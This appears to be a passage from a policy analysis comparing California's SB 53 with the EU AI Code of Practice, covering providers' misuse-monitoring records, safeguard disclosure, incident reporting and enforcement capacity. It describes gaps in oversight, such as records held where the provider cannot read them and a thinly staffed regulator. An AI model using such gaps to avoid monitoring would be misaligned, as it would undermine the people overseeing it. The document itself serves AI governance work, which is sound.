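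A company that redacts a required document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It's unclear whether this rule covers details left out of a summary, since the law requires only a summary. OpenAI can leave out less under the Code, because it must give the AI Office a description of every safeguard.

### If the misuse records move to the customer

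Suppose a provider covered by both regimes moves the records it uses to detect misuse from its own servers to its customers' storage, as Anthropic does with EFS. The model and its real-time classifiers stay the same.

In California, the provider's duties depend mostly on what it wrote in its framework. If it promised only to monitor for misuse, it wouldn't have to change anything. If it promised to hold the records itself for 30 days, it would have to amend the framework before moving them or break its commitment. If the amendment was "material", a term the law doesn't define, the provider would then have 30 days to publish the amended version and a justification.

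The provider probably wouldn't need a new transparency report, because the model itself hasn't changed. It wouldn't have to notify the state or publish evidence that detection works as well as before. But if it claimed that protection against catastrophic risk was no weaker, the ban on misleading statements would apply.

In the EU, the provider has to check two documents. Its framework describes its safeguards only at a high level, so it might still be accurate. Its report on the model describes every safeguard in more detail and would probably be out of date. But the provider has to update that report only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, and a provider that considers the new system equally good can decide that it has no such grounds. If it approves an update to either document, it has five business days to give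 the AI Office the new version.

The AI Office also normally gets an updated report on a provider's most capable models every six months. Providers can skip the update if a model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances" haven't changed. The Code lists human oversight and vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", but doesn't specify which of the items listed there are affordances. The provider could argue that moving the records changed none of these, and the AI Office could disagree.

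The Code doesn't require the provider to publish evidence that protection is no weaker, either. The provider must keep a detailed, current description of its safeguards and a record of its key decisions, and the AI Office can ask for both. It would be sensible for the office to ask for results from the same staged attacks against the old and new systems.

Moving the records could also make incidents harder to report. The Code eventually requires an analysis of the causes, including the inputs involved. If those inputs are in the customer's storage and the provider can't read them, the provider needs the customer's help or has to report that information is missing. Customers may also delete the records after 30 days, while the provider has to keep the information it gathers about an incident for at least five years, so someone has to copy the relevant records before they are deleted.

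It's also unclear when the provider would become aware of an incident. The five-day limit applies to reasonable suspicion as well as established facts, but an alert that gives only a category and severity could easily be a false alarm. Contracts should specify how quickly the customer has to investigate.

### Enforcement and challenges by December 2026

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Enforcement for older models doesn't begin until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but not these powers over general-purpose models.

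The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered outside evaluations and monitoring after release, the parts of the Code most relevant to EFS and PSP. In November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

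The AI Office may struggle to check providers' answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has asked for expert advice on embedded evaluations.

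The main threat to SB 53 is federal action. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 still took effect, but it yields to federal law where the two conflict, so Congress could override it. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws only if it passes rigorous federal rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on frontier AI.

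### How much detail to require

Providers argue that detailed disclosure helps attackers, which is a good reason to keep a classifier's exact rules private. The EU largely deals with this problem by having providers send the details to a regulator, although an office holding several companies' full descriptions is an attractive target for hackers.

Companies also object to the work involved. In a submission on a draft of the Code, industry lobbyists complained that giving outside evaluators time, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing practice, and proposed alternatives such as bug bounties. That proposal looks weaker now that Anthropic's automated attacker has outperformed the company's bug bounties. The lobbyists also wanted companies to update their reports only after major changes in risk, and the exceptions in the final Code partly allow this.

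The burden seems manageable for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller companies can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template based mainly on the Code.

Critics can reply that even a long framework may set no standard a company could fail. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the thresholds don't have to be measurable. A company could promise "robust" safeguards and decide for itself what the word means. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make as it implements the law.

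The Code requires companies to define measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do. A model that reaches a tier needs stronger safeguards, but the Code sets no minimum for how many attacks those safeguards should stop. Anthropic's roadmap comes closer to setting one, because it uses the first Constitutional Classifiers as a minimum for robustness.

A legal minimum for monitoring across requests would be harder to write, because regulators would first need a test that works on systems as different as EFS and PSP. A fixed pass mark could also become outdated as attackers improve. Regulators could start by requiring providers to publish results on a common test, then set a minimum once they know what good systems can achieve.
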